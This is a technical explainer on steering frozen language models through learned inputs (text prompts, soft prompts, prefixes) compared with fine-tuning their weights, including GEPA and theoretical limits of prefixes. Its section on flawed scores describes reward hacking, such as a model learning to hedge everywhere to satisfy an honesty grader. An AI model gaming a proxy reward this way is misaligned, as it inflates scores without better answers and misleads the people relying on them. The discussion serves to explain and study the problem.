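# Steering frozen models by optimizing their inputs instead of their parameters

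## Background: what is fixed and what is optimized

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and its context, the text it is given when it runs. Changing either one can change a trained model's behaviour. Weight fine-tuning continues the training and updates some or all of the weights. Input-space optimization keeps the model frozen, meaning that its weights don't change, and searches for an input that makes it score higher on some objective.

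The optimized input may be an ordinary instruction, a string of real words and symbols that reads as gibberish, or a soft prompt, which is a short sequence of learned vectors that is placed before the text and need not match any word. Image generators have other inputs that can be optimized, such as the random noise from which a picture starts and the negative embedding, a vector that the generator steers away from.

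### From tokens to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A lookup table turns each token into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, or vector. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which changes them, and the intermediate vectors are the model's activations. The eight-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 has 32 layers, and each of its embeddings has 4,096 entries, according to Xiao and Zhu's *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025).

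In each layer, attention moves information from one position in the text to another. Multiplying the vector at a position by three weight matrices gives a query, a key and a value. The layer scores the query against the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. This is written softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values and d is the dimension of the queries and keys. A small network then processes each position separately. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats.

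Attention is also how an added input influences a frozen model. An input placed at the front of the context supplies keys and values that every later position can draw on in every layer. But fixed matrices compute those keys and values, as well as the queries that select among them, so the added input can redirect the model's computation only within the limits those matrices set.

The model is a conditional distribution p(y | c, x; θ), where y is the output, c is the part of the context that the developer controls, x is the user's question and θ is the weights. The probability of y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given c, x and the tokens before it.

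### One function, two searches

Let r(x, y) be a reward, a number that grades output y for question x. The two ways of changing the model are two maximizations of the same average:

Weight fine-tuning: choose θ to maximize E[r(x, y)], with y drawn from p(y | c₀, x; θ).

Input-space optimization: choose c to maximize E[r(x, y)], with y drawn from p(y | c, x; θ₀).

The subscript 0 marks what stays fixed, and E is the average over questions and sampled outputs. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) sets up the comparison in much the same way. Each choice of weights or prompt there defines a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to outputs.

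Optimizing weights and optimizing text look symmetric on paper, but they differ in practice. Weights are continuous, so an optimizer can compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to each weight improves the objective. There is nothing halfway between the words "perhaps" and "never", so a search over text has to propose candidates and compare their scores. Soft prompts are continuous vectors that need not correspond to text, so an optimizer can use gradients on them too. They are also small. Twenty vectors in the Llama model above contain 81,920 numbers, compared with the model's eight billion weights.

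One task that fits both problems is getting a model to say "I don't know" when it would probably be wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) used a reward with an adjustable threshold τ between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong answer earns −τ, and "IDK" earns 0. If the chance of being right is q, the expected reward for answering is q(1 − τ) − (1 − q)τ = q − τ, so answering is better than abstaining only when q exceeds τ. At τ = 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one earns −0.85.

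### Examples, rewards and small updates

Supervised fine-tuning needs example inputs paired with the desired outputs. The optimizer adjusts the weights to raise the probability of each output, token by token, given its input. *R-Tuning* (2023) used this method to teach models to express uncertainty. Each training text contains a question, an answer and a statement of whether the model is sure, and the loss covers only the answer and the statement.

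Reinforcement learning needs only a way to grade outputs. The model generates several outputs, the reward scores them, and the optimizer raises the probability of those that score above a baseline. The reward can be a fixed rule, as in the abstention example, or a reward model, which is a second network that learns to score outputs from people's choices between pairs of them. Terven and colleagues used the average reward of the other responses to the same question as the baseline. With this baseline, a sensible reward can fail to teach the model to abstain. If every sampled response is an answer, τ lowers all the rewards equally and cancels when the baseline is subtracted. The penalty for a mistake therefore affects training only when some of the samples already say "IDK".

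Neither method has to change all the weights. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, keeps each original weight matrix and learns an update to add to it, built as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an update of rank 16, that means training 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. According to *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (Lialin, Deshpande and colleagues, 2023), LoRA trains 0.01 to 0.5% of a model's parameters, but adding the updates changes about 30% of them. LoRA is therefore a form of weight fine-tuning that trains few parameters, and should not be confused with changing the input, although both leave the developer with a small file.

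Developers can use examples and rewards to optimize a model's inputs as well as its parameters. They can fit a soft prompt to worked examples, or keep the instruction that earns the highest reward.

### When the score is wrong

The reward is almost always a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward by exploiting its errors instead of doing the task well. For example, if an honesty grader counted hedging phrases, weight training would make the model hedge everywhere, and a prompt search would settle on an instruction such as "begin every answer by saying you are unsure". Both would raise the score without making the answers more informative. Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy still rises while true quality falls.

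The abstention example includes a real case of a badly chosen proxy. If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a guess never scores lower than "IDK", so the reward always favours guessing. In an earlier round of experiments, Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, on that reward. They then graded it on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, using the rule that penalizes mistakes. It scored 0.167 lower per question than the same model trained on the penalizing rule. That rule is better but still flawed, because it judges correctness by matching answers against an accepted list. In an audit of 150 responses, the team found 40 correct ones that the matching had marked wrong. The sample was deliberately uneven, so it can't be used to estimate the overall error rate, but an optimizer could still exploit such errors.

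A common safeguard is to keep the adapted model close to the original, with closeness usually measured by KL divergence. This is the average, under the new probabilities, of the logarithm of the ratio between each output's new probability and its old one. If a model answers a question 90% of the time and abstains 10% of the time, and after adaptation does each half the time, the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51, treating all answers as one outcome. If the probabilities had not changed, it would be zero. In reinforcement learning, the optimizer subtracts a multiple of this quantity from the reward. Because KL divergence depends only on output probabilities, it applies to a new prompt as well as to new weights. Prompt length is not a good measure of closeness because, as Wahi points out, one added line can change behaviour a great deal, while a long addition can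 leave it almost unchanged.

### The example in three forms

The simplest approach to the abstention problem is to instruct the model. Terven and colleagues told the unmodified Qwen3-14B the threshold, showed it two demonstrations and asked for a brief answer or "IDK". It answered 79.4% of 2,000 TriviaQA questions, and 42.9% of those answers were wrong. Four variants of reinforcement learning with LoRA reduced the error rate among answers to between 22.1% and 31.0%.

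That looks like a clear win for changing the weights, but two things weaken it. The trained models answered only 27.5 to 46.3% of the questions, and just one of the four variants averaged a score above zero, which is what a program that always says "IDK" would get. And the researchers wrote the instruction by hand. Nobody searched for a better one, so the experiment compares optimized weights with an unoptimized input. (The best result came from leaving the answering model and its prompt alone and training a separate checker to decide which answers to release. With it the system answered 30.9% of the questions and got 14.5% of those wrong.)

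A fairer comparison comes from work on hallucination, where a model adds content that its source text does not support. In *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks*, Jones, Palangi and colleagues (2023) optimized the system message and the model's weights separately against the same objective. The training task was to pick names from a list, which makes an invented name easy to catch. In one arm they learned vectors to add to the embedded system message, the standing instruction at the top of the context, and in the other they fine-tuned all the weights. Both arms included a KL term that held the model's outputs steady on unrelated reference prompts. They then tested the results on search questions, meeting summaries and clinical reports, with GPT-4 as the judge.

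On Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model, the average hallucination rate was 25.8% before any change, 18.3% with the learned vectors and 31.5% after full fine-tuning. On Vicuna, which is the same size, the rate started at 35.9%, and the two methods nearly tied at 33.4% and 33.7%. Without the reference prompts, both methods made Vicuna worse, with rates of 48.3% for the vectors and 58.2% for fine-tuning. These results cover only small models from 2023 and a single training task, but the Orca result shows that a larger search space can lead to a worse outcome, presumably because it leaves more room to learn quirks of the training task. The Vicuna result suggests that the KL term can matter more than the choice between vectors and weights.

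### Why anyone searches over inputs

Users often have no choice but to leave the weights fixed. The owners of closed models sell access to outputs and keep the weights, and those that offer fine-tuning can withdraw it. OpenAI announced limits on self-serve fine-tuning in May 2026. According to the company notice quoted in a forum thread, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, existing customers can start new training jobs only until 6 January 2027, and the models they have already tuned will run until OpenAI retires the base model. Other firms are making fine-tuning more available. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a hosted service that lets customers fine-tune models with their own data and rewards, but this is little help to a customer tied to a particular closed model.

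Lack of access to a model's weights is a reason to optimize text prompts, but not soft prompts. Training a soft prompt normally requires backpropagating gradients through the whole network, which requires access to the weights even though they don't change.

Optimizing inputs also makes it convenient to serve many tasks, because their prompts can all share one copy of the model's weights. Full fine-tuning needs a separate copy for each task. LoRA updates are small enough to share a base model too, so this is mainly an advantage over full fine-tuning.

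The resource savings are less clear. Lialin and colleagues estimate in their survey that training a model takes 12 to 20 times as much GPU memory as its weights occupy, because the optimizer stores several extra numbers for each weight it adjusts. Soft prompts avoid most of that storage, and a search over text avoids all of it. But soft prompts still require a backward pass, and Lialin and colleagues found that they took more resources to train than expected. Any added input also takes up room in the context every time the model runs, while a merged LoRA update takes up none.

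The last reason to optimize an input instead of the parameters is the hope that an input will be easier to inspect and remove. This matters most when the change is meant to make a model safer.

### Three questions

How far these advantages hold up depends on three factors. One is a method's reach, the range of behaviours it can produce from a given model within a given budget. Optimizing an input may only elicit what the model has already learned, while changing the weights might teach it something new. Wahi cautions that an optimizer may not find everything its method can express. A prompt search can therefore beat a training run even if changing the weights could in principle achieve everything the prompt does.

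Optimizing inputs and optimizing parameters may also differ in how prone they are to reward hacking. Both maximize the same flawed score, but input optimization searches a smaller space of changes. It is unclear whether this protects against the score's errors or only leads the search to exploit different ones.

The third concerns inspection and reversal. A person can read a text prompt, compare it with earlier versions and delete it, though Wahi warns that a readable edit may still have unforeseen effects. Learned vectors are not readable in this way. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) placed such vectors before logic puzzles and judged them by which answers they changed, but did not try to translate them into a sentence. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning as hard to reverse and methods that leave the weights alone as easy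 to reverse, and treats the point as almost too obvious to measure. The methods it calls easy to reverse include steering vectors, which are directions added to the activations while the model runs and change neither the weights nor the input.

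## Soft prompts, prefixes and searched text: how each is trained

Developers can place three kinds of learned input in front of a language model's text. A hard prompt is a sequence of tokens from the vocabulary, which need not read as sensible text. Each token's embedding is fixed, so an optimizer can only choose which tokens to use. A soft prompt of m vectors is an m × d matrix P, where d is the width of the model's embeddings, and the optimizer can set every entry freely. The model receives [P; E(x)], the rows of P followed by the embeddings of the text x. A prefix of m positions consists of m keys and m values for every layer, which the optimizer can also set freely. Later tokens attend to these as they would to the keys and values of real tokens.

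Researchers use the names "soft prompt" and "prefix" loosely. *How You Begin is How You Reason* (Xu, Chen and Chen, 2026) calls its soft prompts "prefixes", while *P-Tuning v2* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2021) trains prefixes but calls the method "deep prompt tuning".

### How the three kinds nest

Every hard prompt is also a soft prompt, because a developer can copy its token embeddings into P and get the same output. Every soft prompt at the front of the text is equivalent to a prefix. To convert it, the developer runs it through the frozen model once and saves the keys and values that each layer computes. Later tokens interact with earlier ones only through keys and values, as Phang (2024) points out in *Investigating the Effectiveness of HyperTuning via Gisting*, so the saved keys and values have the same effect as the soft prompt. The text must keep the position numbers it would have had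 after the soft prompt, because models are sensitive to position.

Most soft prompts have no equivalent in text, because almost no vector is the embedding of a real token. A soft prompt sets only the input vectors, and the frozen weights compute its keys and values from them. A prefix sets the keys and values directly, so it can hold combinations that no input vectors would produce. Li and Liang (2021), who introduced prefixes in *Prefix-Tuning*, also rank text prompts, soft prompts and prefixes in order of increasing expressive power, and they got clearly worse results when they trained only the input embeddings.

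This nesting assumes inputs of the same length and a model that processes text from left to right. In an encoder, where every position attends to every other, a soft prompt's activations depend on the text that follows it, so no fixed set of keys and values can reproduce them. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) uses T5, a Google model with such an encoder, and describes this dependence on the text as an advantage of soft prompts over prefixes.

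### Size and access

The seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 has 32 layers, and its embeddings, keys and values all have width 4,096. Twenty soft tokens take 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 numbers, as in the earlier example. A prefix of 20 positions needs a key and a value at each position in each layer, or 2 × 32 × 20 × 4,096 = 5,242,880 numbers.

For comparison, *LoRA* (2021), which introduced low-rank adaptation, adapts only the query and value matrices in most of its experiments. This model has 64 such matrices, and at rank 16 each update takes 131,072 numbers, for a total of 8,388,608. Lialin and colleagues recommend adapting every weight matrix, which would make the total several times larger.

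| Learned artifact | Numbers stored | Share of 7 billion weights | Access needed to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prompt, 20 tokens | 20 token numbers | negligible | text only |
| Soft prompt, 20 vectors | 81,920 | 0.001% | input embeddings |
| Prefix, 20 positions | 5,242,880 | 0.07% | attention cache |
| LoRA, rank 16, query and value matrices | 8,388,608 | 0.12% | weights |

A prefix of 32 positions would hold exactly as many numbers as this LoRA update. A soft prompt would need 2,048 vectors to match it. (Newer models such as Llama 3 share keys and values between parts of the attention layer, so their prefixes are smaller.)

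Anyone who can type into a model can use a hard prompt. A soft prompt requires an interface that accepts vectors in place of tokens. A prefix requires write access to the attention cache, which stores keys and values so that the program doesn't recompute them for each new token. An API that accepts and returns only text therefore supports neither soft prompts nor prefixes. Training either one also requires access to the weights.

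### Training a soft prompt

Prompt tuning is the basic method for training a soft prompt on examples. The developer first chooses the prompt's length and starting values. Lester and colleagues tried starting with random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, the embeddings of common tokens, and the embeddings of the desired answers, such as the labels in a classification task. The labels worked best in the smaller models, but the starting values made no difference in the largest, which had 11 billion weights.

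In each training step, the program places P in front of the embedded text, runs the frozen layers and computes the loss, −log p(y | P, x). The loss is small when the model gives the desired output y a high probability. The program then works backwards from the loss to the input. Let h₀ = [P; E(x)] be the input and hₗ the output of layer l, with h_L the output of the last layer. By the chain rule,

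∂loss/∂h₀ = (∂loss/∂h_L) · J_L · … · J₂ · J₁

where Jₗ is the matrix of derivatives of layer l's output with respect to its input. Each of these matrices depends on the frozen weights and on the activations from the forward run. The program keeps only the part of the result that belongs to P and takes a small step against it: P ← P − η · ∂loss/∂P, where η is the learning rate. Lester and colleagues repeated this for 30,000 steps on batches of 32 examples, with η at 0.3, and kept the version that did best on held-out data.

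The frozen model was a modified version of Google's released T5. The original had been trained to fill gaps in text, with outputs that always began with a special marker, and this pattern was hard to override with a prompt alone. Several mid-sized versions scored zero on many tasks because they never produced a valid answer. The team fixed this by training T5's weights on ordinary text continuation for up to 100,000 more steps before freezing them. This extra training was needed only once for all tasks, but it means the soft prompts' success depended partly on an earlier change to the weights.

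Much of the later work tries to make the training more reliable or the prompt smaller. Li, Su and Collier (2025), in *A Survey on Prompt Tuning*, report that the basic method converges slowly and is sensitive to its starting values and learning rate. Their survey covers several remedies:

- Decomposed prompt tuning writes P as the product of two thin matrices, as LoRA does for weight updates. At rank 10, a prompt of 100 vectors of width 4,096 takes 41,960 numbers instead of 409,600.
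- Residual prompt tuning passes each vector through a small network and adds the result to the original vector, which speeds up convergence.
- Soft prompt transfer starts from a prompt that someone has already trained on a similar task.
- Mixture methods train several short prompts, along with a gate that picks one for each input.

Xu and colleagues trained soft prompts by reinforcement learning. They initialized the prompts with the embeddings of written strategies for solving maths problems, such as introducing variables and solving the equations exactly, or splitting the problem into cases.

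For each problem, the model generated four responses with each of two soft prompts. A response earned a reward of 1 if its final answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong. The average of the four rewards served as the baseline, and the optimizer changed only the prompt vectors. Responses earned a small extra reward if a classifier could tell which prompt had produced them, which kept the two prompts from converging on one strategy.

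Training the prompts took between a sixth and a third of the GPU time of reinforcement learning on all the weights. This reduction is much smaller than the reduction in trained parameters, because the model still has to generate every response. The team also left out the usual KL penalty because they wanted to encourage exploration.

### Training a prefix

Prefix tuning uses the same loss and the same backward pass, but the gradient reaches the prefix directly in every layer. A soft prompt can influence a late layer only by way of all the layers before it. At each text position, the effect of a prefix on attention is a weighted average:

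output = (1 − α) · (attention over the text) + α · (attention over the prefix)

Here α is the share of attention that goes to the prefix. The prefix keys determine α for a given query, and the prefix values determine what the prefix contributes to the output.

Li and Liang found that training the keys and values directly was unstable and very sensitive to the learning rate and starting values, so they used a temporary feed-forward network to generate them. Each position in the prefix had a shorter list of numbers (512 for the task of describing data tables in words), which the network expanded into that position's keys and values for all layers. The optimizer trained the lists and the network together. After training, they ran the network once more, saved the keys and values it produced, and discarded the network and the lists.

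The temporary network can be far larger than the prefix it produces. *Probing Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Language Models with Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2023) gives the number of trained parameters as h(2Lr + l), where h is the embedding width, L is the number of layers, r is the length of each short list and l is the number of prefix positions. For the 32-layer model above, with r = 512 and l = 20, training adjusts about 134 million parameters to produce a prefix of 5.2 million numbers.

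How much the network helps is less settled. When Phang trained prefixes for Llama 2 from random starting values, the average score over eight tasks was 77.3 with the network and 57.7 without it. Liu and colleagues, working with smaller models, found that it helped on some datasets but made little difference or hurt performance on others. In *Revisiting Prefix-tuning*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) explain the cases where it helps by noting that the network derives the key and the value at each position from the same short list. They show that this shared structure reduces the number of examples needed to estimate a good prefix.

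Starting values matter most when examples are scarce. Li and Liang got much better results by running real words through the model and starting from the resulting activations. Words related to the task, such as "summarization", worked slightly better than unrelated ones, such as "elephant", but both beat random numbers.

P-Tuning v2 adapted prefix tuning to tasks such as classifying sentences and labelling the names in a text. Liu and colleagues made the temporary network optional and adjusted the prefix length to the task, using fewer than 20 positions for simple classification and around 100 for labelling every word. They also replaced the model's output layer with a small new one that gives a label directly. They trained this layer along with the prefix, so P-Tuning v2 trains a few thousand weights as well as an input. The new layer doesn't seem to explain the method's success, because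 the team got similar results with the original one.

They also found that, with the same number of trained parameters, prefixes in the later layers always worked better than prefixes in the earlier ones. On one task, a prefix in only the last eight of 24 layers did almost as well as one in all of them.

Prefix tuning has since lost ground to LoRA. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the prefix and the text competing for attention. If every position scored equally, a 20-position prefix would get 20% of the attention when followed by 80 tokens of text, but only 0.5% when followed by 4,000, a length modern models often reach while reasoning. A longer prefix gets more attention but leaves less for the question.

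The team moves the learned part out of the average. Their method leaves attention over the text unchanged and adds a separate term, φ(q)M, where φ is a fixed function of the query q and M is a trained matrix. The length of the text no longer dilutes the learned part. But M can't be stored in an attention cache as keys and values, and it works much more like an extra layer of weights than an input.

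### Why gradients don't work on text

Tokens are discrete, so the loss has no gradient with respect to the choice of token. The gradient can be computed at the token's embedding, as in prompt tuning, but a gradient step almost always lands on a vector that belongs to no token. The nearest real token may be so far away that switching to it raises the loss. Trying every prompt is also infeasible, because Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ prompts of 20 tokens.

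Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, studied the problem of deciding whether a model has a hard prompt, within a length limit, that brings its loss on a set of questions and answers below a given level. They proved that this problem is NP-complete, so no fast method can solve every case unless P = NP. Such a method would also solve a large family of other problems that have no known fast solution. The proof constructs a model for which finding the right prompt amounts to solving 3-SAT, a logic puzzle, and the result holds even with a single question and answer. But it concerns the worst case, so good prompts for ordinary models may still be easy to find, and a developer rarely needs the best possible one.

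### GEPA: rewriting prompts from feedback

Many current methods search for text by having a language model propose it. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe one that works on any system with one or more prompts, including systems built on closed models. The name is short for Genetic-Pareto. The developer supplies a first prompt, some example tasks and a way of scoring the results. GEPA sets aside part of the examples as a validation set for comparing prompts. It starts with a pool that holds only the first prompt, and then repeats these steps until it has used up its budget of runs:

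1. Pick a prompt from the pool.
2. Run the system with it on a few example tasks. Record the model's reasoning and outputs, the scores, and any text the grader produces, such as an error message from a compiler.
3. Show all of this to a language model, together with the current prompt. Ask it to work out which parts of the prompt led to the successes and failures, and to write a better version.
4. Run the new version on the same tasks, and discard it unless its average score is higher.
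5. Score a successful version on the whole validation set and add it to the pool.

At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the validation set. If the system has several prompts, GEPA revises them in rotation.

The method for picking a prompt in step 1 keeps the search from getting stuck. For each validation example, GEPA records which prompts score highest. It drops any prompt that another one matches or beats on every example, then picks among the rest in proportion to the number of examples on which each is the best. Suppose prompt A is the best on three examples, and prompt B is the best on a fourth, which A gets wrong. A search that always revised the prompt with the highest average would never return to B. GEPA picks B a quarter of the time, so it can still build on what made B work on the fourth example. In a test with Qwen3 8B, this rule produced about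 twice the improvement of always revising the prompt with the highest average.

GEPA has an advantage over reinforcement learning because it gets more information from each run. Reinforcement learning reduces a run to one number. In the abstention task, for example, a wrong answer scores −0.85 regardless of the reason. A grader for GEPA could add that the model guessed an exact date, and the language model in step 3 could turn that into a rule about dates. GEPA therefore depends on the grader giving useful explanations and the language model inferring the right rules from them.

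Agrawal and colleagues optimized several systems, including one that searches for documents twice to answer a question. The original prompt for the second search was one line asking for a query, given the question and a summary of the first search's results. The optimized prompt fills most of a page and instructs the model to look for what is still missing instead of rephrasing the question. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the query should name the region.

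With Qwen3 8B, the search used about 1,800 to 7,100 runs, depending on the task. Most of these runs scored prompts on the validation set, and at most a few hundred produced the feedback that led to the best prompts.

Earlier prompt optimizers often did best by choosing worked examples for the prompt. Agrawal and colleagues got better results from instructions alone, which they attribute partly to models having become better at following instructions and analysing their own mistakes.

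Token-level gradient search, used in the 2020 method AutoPrompt, uses the gradient at each token's embedding to shortlist replacements, then runs the model to find which ones lower the loss. It needs access to the weights and often produces gibberish, whereas GEPA needs only text and scores and produces readable instructions.

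## What a learned input can and cannot make a frozen model do: the theory

A learned input influences the rest of the text only through attention. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) found in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work* that a prefix can't change which parts of the text an attention head favours over others. It can only reduce the attention on all of them by the same proportion and add something fixed to the head's output.

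### Inside one attention head

Consider one head at one position in the text, and let wⱼ = exp(scoreⱼ) be the weight of token j before softmax divides by the total. Without a prefix, the output is the weighted average of the values vⱼ:

t = Σwⱼvⱼ / Σwⱼ

A prefix of one position adds a weight w₀ and a value v₀. If α = w₀/(w₀ + Σwⱼ) is again the prefix's share of the attention, the new output is

t′ = (w₀v₀ + Σwⱼvⱼ) / (w₀ + Σwⱼ) = αv₀ + (1 − α)t

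The value v₀ does not depend on the text, so the new output is a mix of a fixed vector and the old output, in proportions that depend on the text.

Suppose two tokens of the text have weights 3 and 1, which gives them shares of 0.75 and 0.25. A prefix with a weight of 4 raises the total to 8, and the shares fall to 0.375 and 0.125. The first token still gets three times as much attention as the second, and no prefix can change that ratio. Fine-tuning can, because it changes the matrices that produce the queries and keys.

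A prefix can hide this limitation on a single text by giving the same output as a new attention pattern would, but it can't do so for every text. Suppose the two tokens have values 10 and 2, so that the old output is 8. Reversing the attention would give 4, and so would a prefix with weight 4 and value 0. If a second text has the same keys but the values are swapped, the old output is 4 and reversing the attention would give 8, but the prefix gives 2. A prefix with value v₀ and a share α of the attention would work for both texts only if αv₀ + 8(1 − α) = 4 and αv₀ + 4(1 − α) = 8. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 1 − α = −1, which is impossible because 1 − α is the share of attention left for the text and can't be negative.

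A prefix with several positions adds several fixed vectors, and the query determines the weight of each. A long prefix could therefore add something different for each text, but trained prefixes hardly do this. Petrov and colleagues found that attention was split among the prefix positions in almost the same way for every input. In their version of the method, one learned vector supplies both the key and the value at a position, and they suspect that attracting attention and supplying useful content are competing goals. Li and Liang also found that longer prefixes help only up to a point. Scores rose up to about 200 positions for summarization and 10 for describing tables, then dipped slightly.

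Real layers add up the outputs of many heads. The formula applies to each head with its own α, so a prefix can almost silence one head and leave another unchanged. The layer as a whole can then change which tokens it favours, even though no single head does.

All of this also applies to soft prompts and text prompts, since both are special cases of prefixes. It may not apply to prompts placed after the user's text, because their activations in later layers depend on that text.

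### Later layers

The first layer's shifted outputs become the second layer's inputs, so the second layer computes different queries and keys. Let μ be the fixed vector that the prefix added, and let H combine the second layer's query and key matrices. If we ignore the small networks between attention layers, the score of position j for the query at position i becomes

(1 − αᵢ)(1 − αⱼ)tᵢᵀHtⱼ + αᵢ(1 − αⱼ)μᵀHtⱼ + αⱼ(1 − αᵢ)tᵢᵀHμ + αᵢαⱼμᵀHμ

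The first term is the old score, scaled down. The second term depends on the content of position j, so it can make some tokens attract more attention than before.

For example, let α be 0.5 everywhere. The last two terms are then the same for every j and cancel in the softmax. Two tokens with weights 3 and 1 had scores of 1.10 and 0, which shrink to 0.27 and 0. If μᵀHtⱼ is 0 for the first token and 4 for the second, the second token's score rises by 0.25 × 4 = 1. The new weights are about 1.3 and 2.7, so the second token now gets about twice as much attention as the first.

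A prefix in one layer can therefore reverse the attention in the next, but only in a restricted way, because each new term depends on a single position, apart from the α factors. The prefix can make a certain kind of token draw more attention from every query, whereas fine-tuning can add a term tᵢᵀΔHtⱼ that links particular queries to particular keys, for instance by making each number attend to other copies of itself. Nobody has worked out how much this restriction matters after dozens of layers, and Petrov and colleagues leave open how far their results apply to large models.

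### Selecting and combining skills

Their experiments used very small transformers, so they could control everything the model had learned. They trained a model with one layer and one head to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. Fine-tuning all the weights taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but a one-position prefix scored 0% on that task. With the prefix, the model still attended to the smallest numbers first, as it had learned to do in training. According to the formula, this failure is almost inevitable in a model with a single layer.

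A second model, with four heads, learned four tasks: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to every number and adding two. Nothing in the input indicated which task to do, so the model did each about a quarter of the time. A one-position prefix was enough to select any of the four, with 90 to 98% accuracy. Petrov and colleagues think the attention layer solves all four tasks in parallel, and that the prefix shifts the activations towards a region that determines which solution the next network uses. Their plots support this, because activations that showed no pattern without a prefix formed four separate clusters when each task's prefix was added.

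Prefixes could also combine skills. In a deeper model trained on the same four tasks, a prefix of 12 positions performed a fifth task, sorting numbers in ascending order and then adding one to each, with 93% accuracy. Prefix-tuning reached only 1% on a task that required replacing each number with how often it occurs, so that 3, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 2, 2, 1. Even a small transformer with two layers and two heads can solve this task exactly, but none of the pretraining tasks involved finding copies of a number or counting them.

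In a four-layer model with the same pretraining, the prefix scored 0% on the counting task, while a LoRA update with the same number of trained parameters reached 92%. The prefix therefore did not fail for lack of parameters. This is stronger evidence than the sorting experiment because, with several layers, the formula no longer guarantees that a prefix will fail. The LoRA update trained only the small networks between attention layers and left the query and key matrices unchanged, so a model can acquire new attention patterns without changing its attention weights. The prefix presumably lacked a way to transform each token according to its content.

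These are toy models, and the conclusions became more cautious over time. Petrov and colleagues wrote in the first version of their paper that prefixes "cannot" learn tasks that need new attention patterns, but changed this to "may not" in the final version.

### Models that an input can fully control

Other theorems, including one from the same paper, seem to show the opposite. If a model has a vocabulary of three tokens, reads one token from the user and replies with one token, there are 3³ = 27 possible rules for replying. A text prompt of one token can select at most three of them. Petrov and colleagues built a transformer in which a soft prompt of one vector can select any of the 27. If m(i) is the desired reply to token i, the vector is (m(1)/3, m(2)/3, m(3)/3). To get the replies 3, 1 and 3, the developer sets it to (1, 1/3, 1). The vector stores the reply to each token, as a lookup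 table does, and the frozen weights only read out the right entry.

Some of this extra capacity exists in real models too. Trying all 32,000 tokens as a one-token prompt for a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model gave 24,426 different completions. Varying a single vector instead gave 46,812 different ten-token outputs, even though the search wasn't exhaustive. But producing many different outputs is much easier than choosing the model's reply to every question.

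Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, proved a more general result by constructing a single attention head that can approximate any continuous function of one input vector, provided that the inputs lie on a sphere and the prefix is long enough. Each prefix position has a key that marks a point on the sphere and a value vector that stores the desired function's output there, so a longer prefix samples the function on a finer grid. An input gives most of its attention to the nearest points, which makes the head's output close to the function's output for that input.

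Their construction uses T + 2 layers for functions of a whole sequence of T vectors. Two layers compress the sequence into a single number, and each of the others computes one output from it. Similarly, *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that there is a single transformer of finite size that can compute any computable function given the right prompt.

### Why the theorems don't conflict

The universality theorems show that there is a transformer that prompts can control completely, while the limitation applies to whatever transformer a developer has. In the 2024 construction, Petrov and colleagues set the weights so that an input gives almost no attention to itself. The prefix's share α is then close to 1, and the old output t, which a prefix can't rearrange, almost disappears. The new output is almost entirely a mix of prefix values, in proportions that depend on the input. Trained prefixes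 hardly used this freedom to vary the mix. The formula t′ = αv₀ + (1 − α)t, extended to many prefix positions, holds for both the constructed transformer and the developer's.

The constructions also don't need new attention patterns. In the lookup table, the head attends to the same positions whichever rule the vector contains. In the construction for sequences, hand-chosen weights combine information from different tokens. Petrov and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that training on real data would produce such weights. They hypothesize that in ordinary models, a prefix changes how the model processes each token, while the pretrained attention patterns still move information between tokens.

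Universality may also require extremely long prefixes. In the 2024 theorem, the prefix length that guarantees an error of ε grows as ε^(−10−14m−4m²), where m is the dimension of the sphere. At m = 8, the smallest dimension the theorem covers, halving the error multiplies this length by 2³⁷⁸, or about 10¹¹⁴. When the weights can be trained, the number of parameters grows as ε^(−m), so halving the error at m = 8 multiplies it by 256. Nobody has shown that prefixes need to be as long as the theorem's bound, and much shorter ones may be enough. But *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers* also gives an exponential lower bound on the number of soft-prompt vectors needed to make a one-layer transformer memorize any dataset.

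*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) proves that a soft prompt can make a one-layer transformer with random, untrained weights approximate any function that doesn't vary too abruptly. The result holds for almost any random draw of the weights, which makes it the strongest challenge to the idea that only specially built models are universal.

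Their proof shows how to build the prompt from n sample inputs and the function's value at each. Each sample gets a prompt vector whose value in the attention layer is the desired output and whose score is high for queries close to the sample input. These requirements are linear equations, fewer than the vector has entries, so they almost always have a solution. An added constant raises the scores of all the prompt vectors until the query's attention to itself is negligible. The transformer then computes a weighted average of the sample outputs, in which the samples closest to the query count most. This is a standard statistical method called the Nadaraya–Watson estimator.

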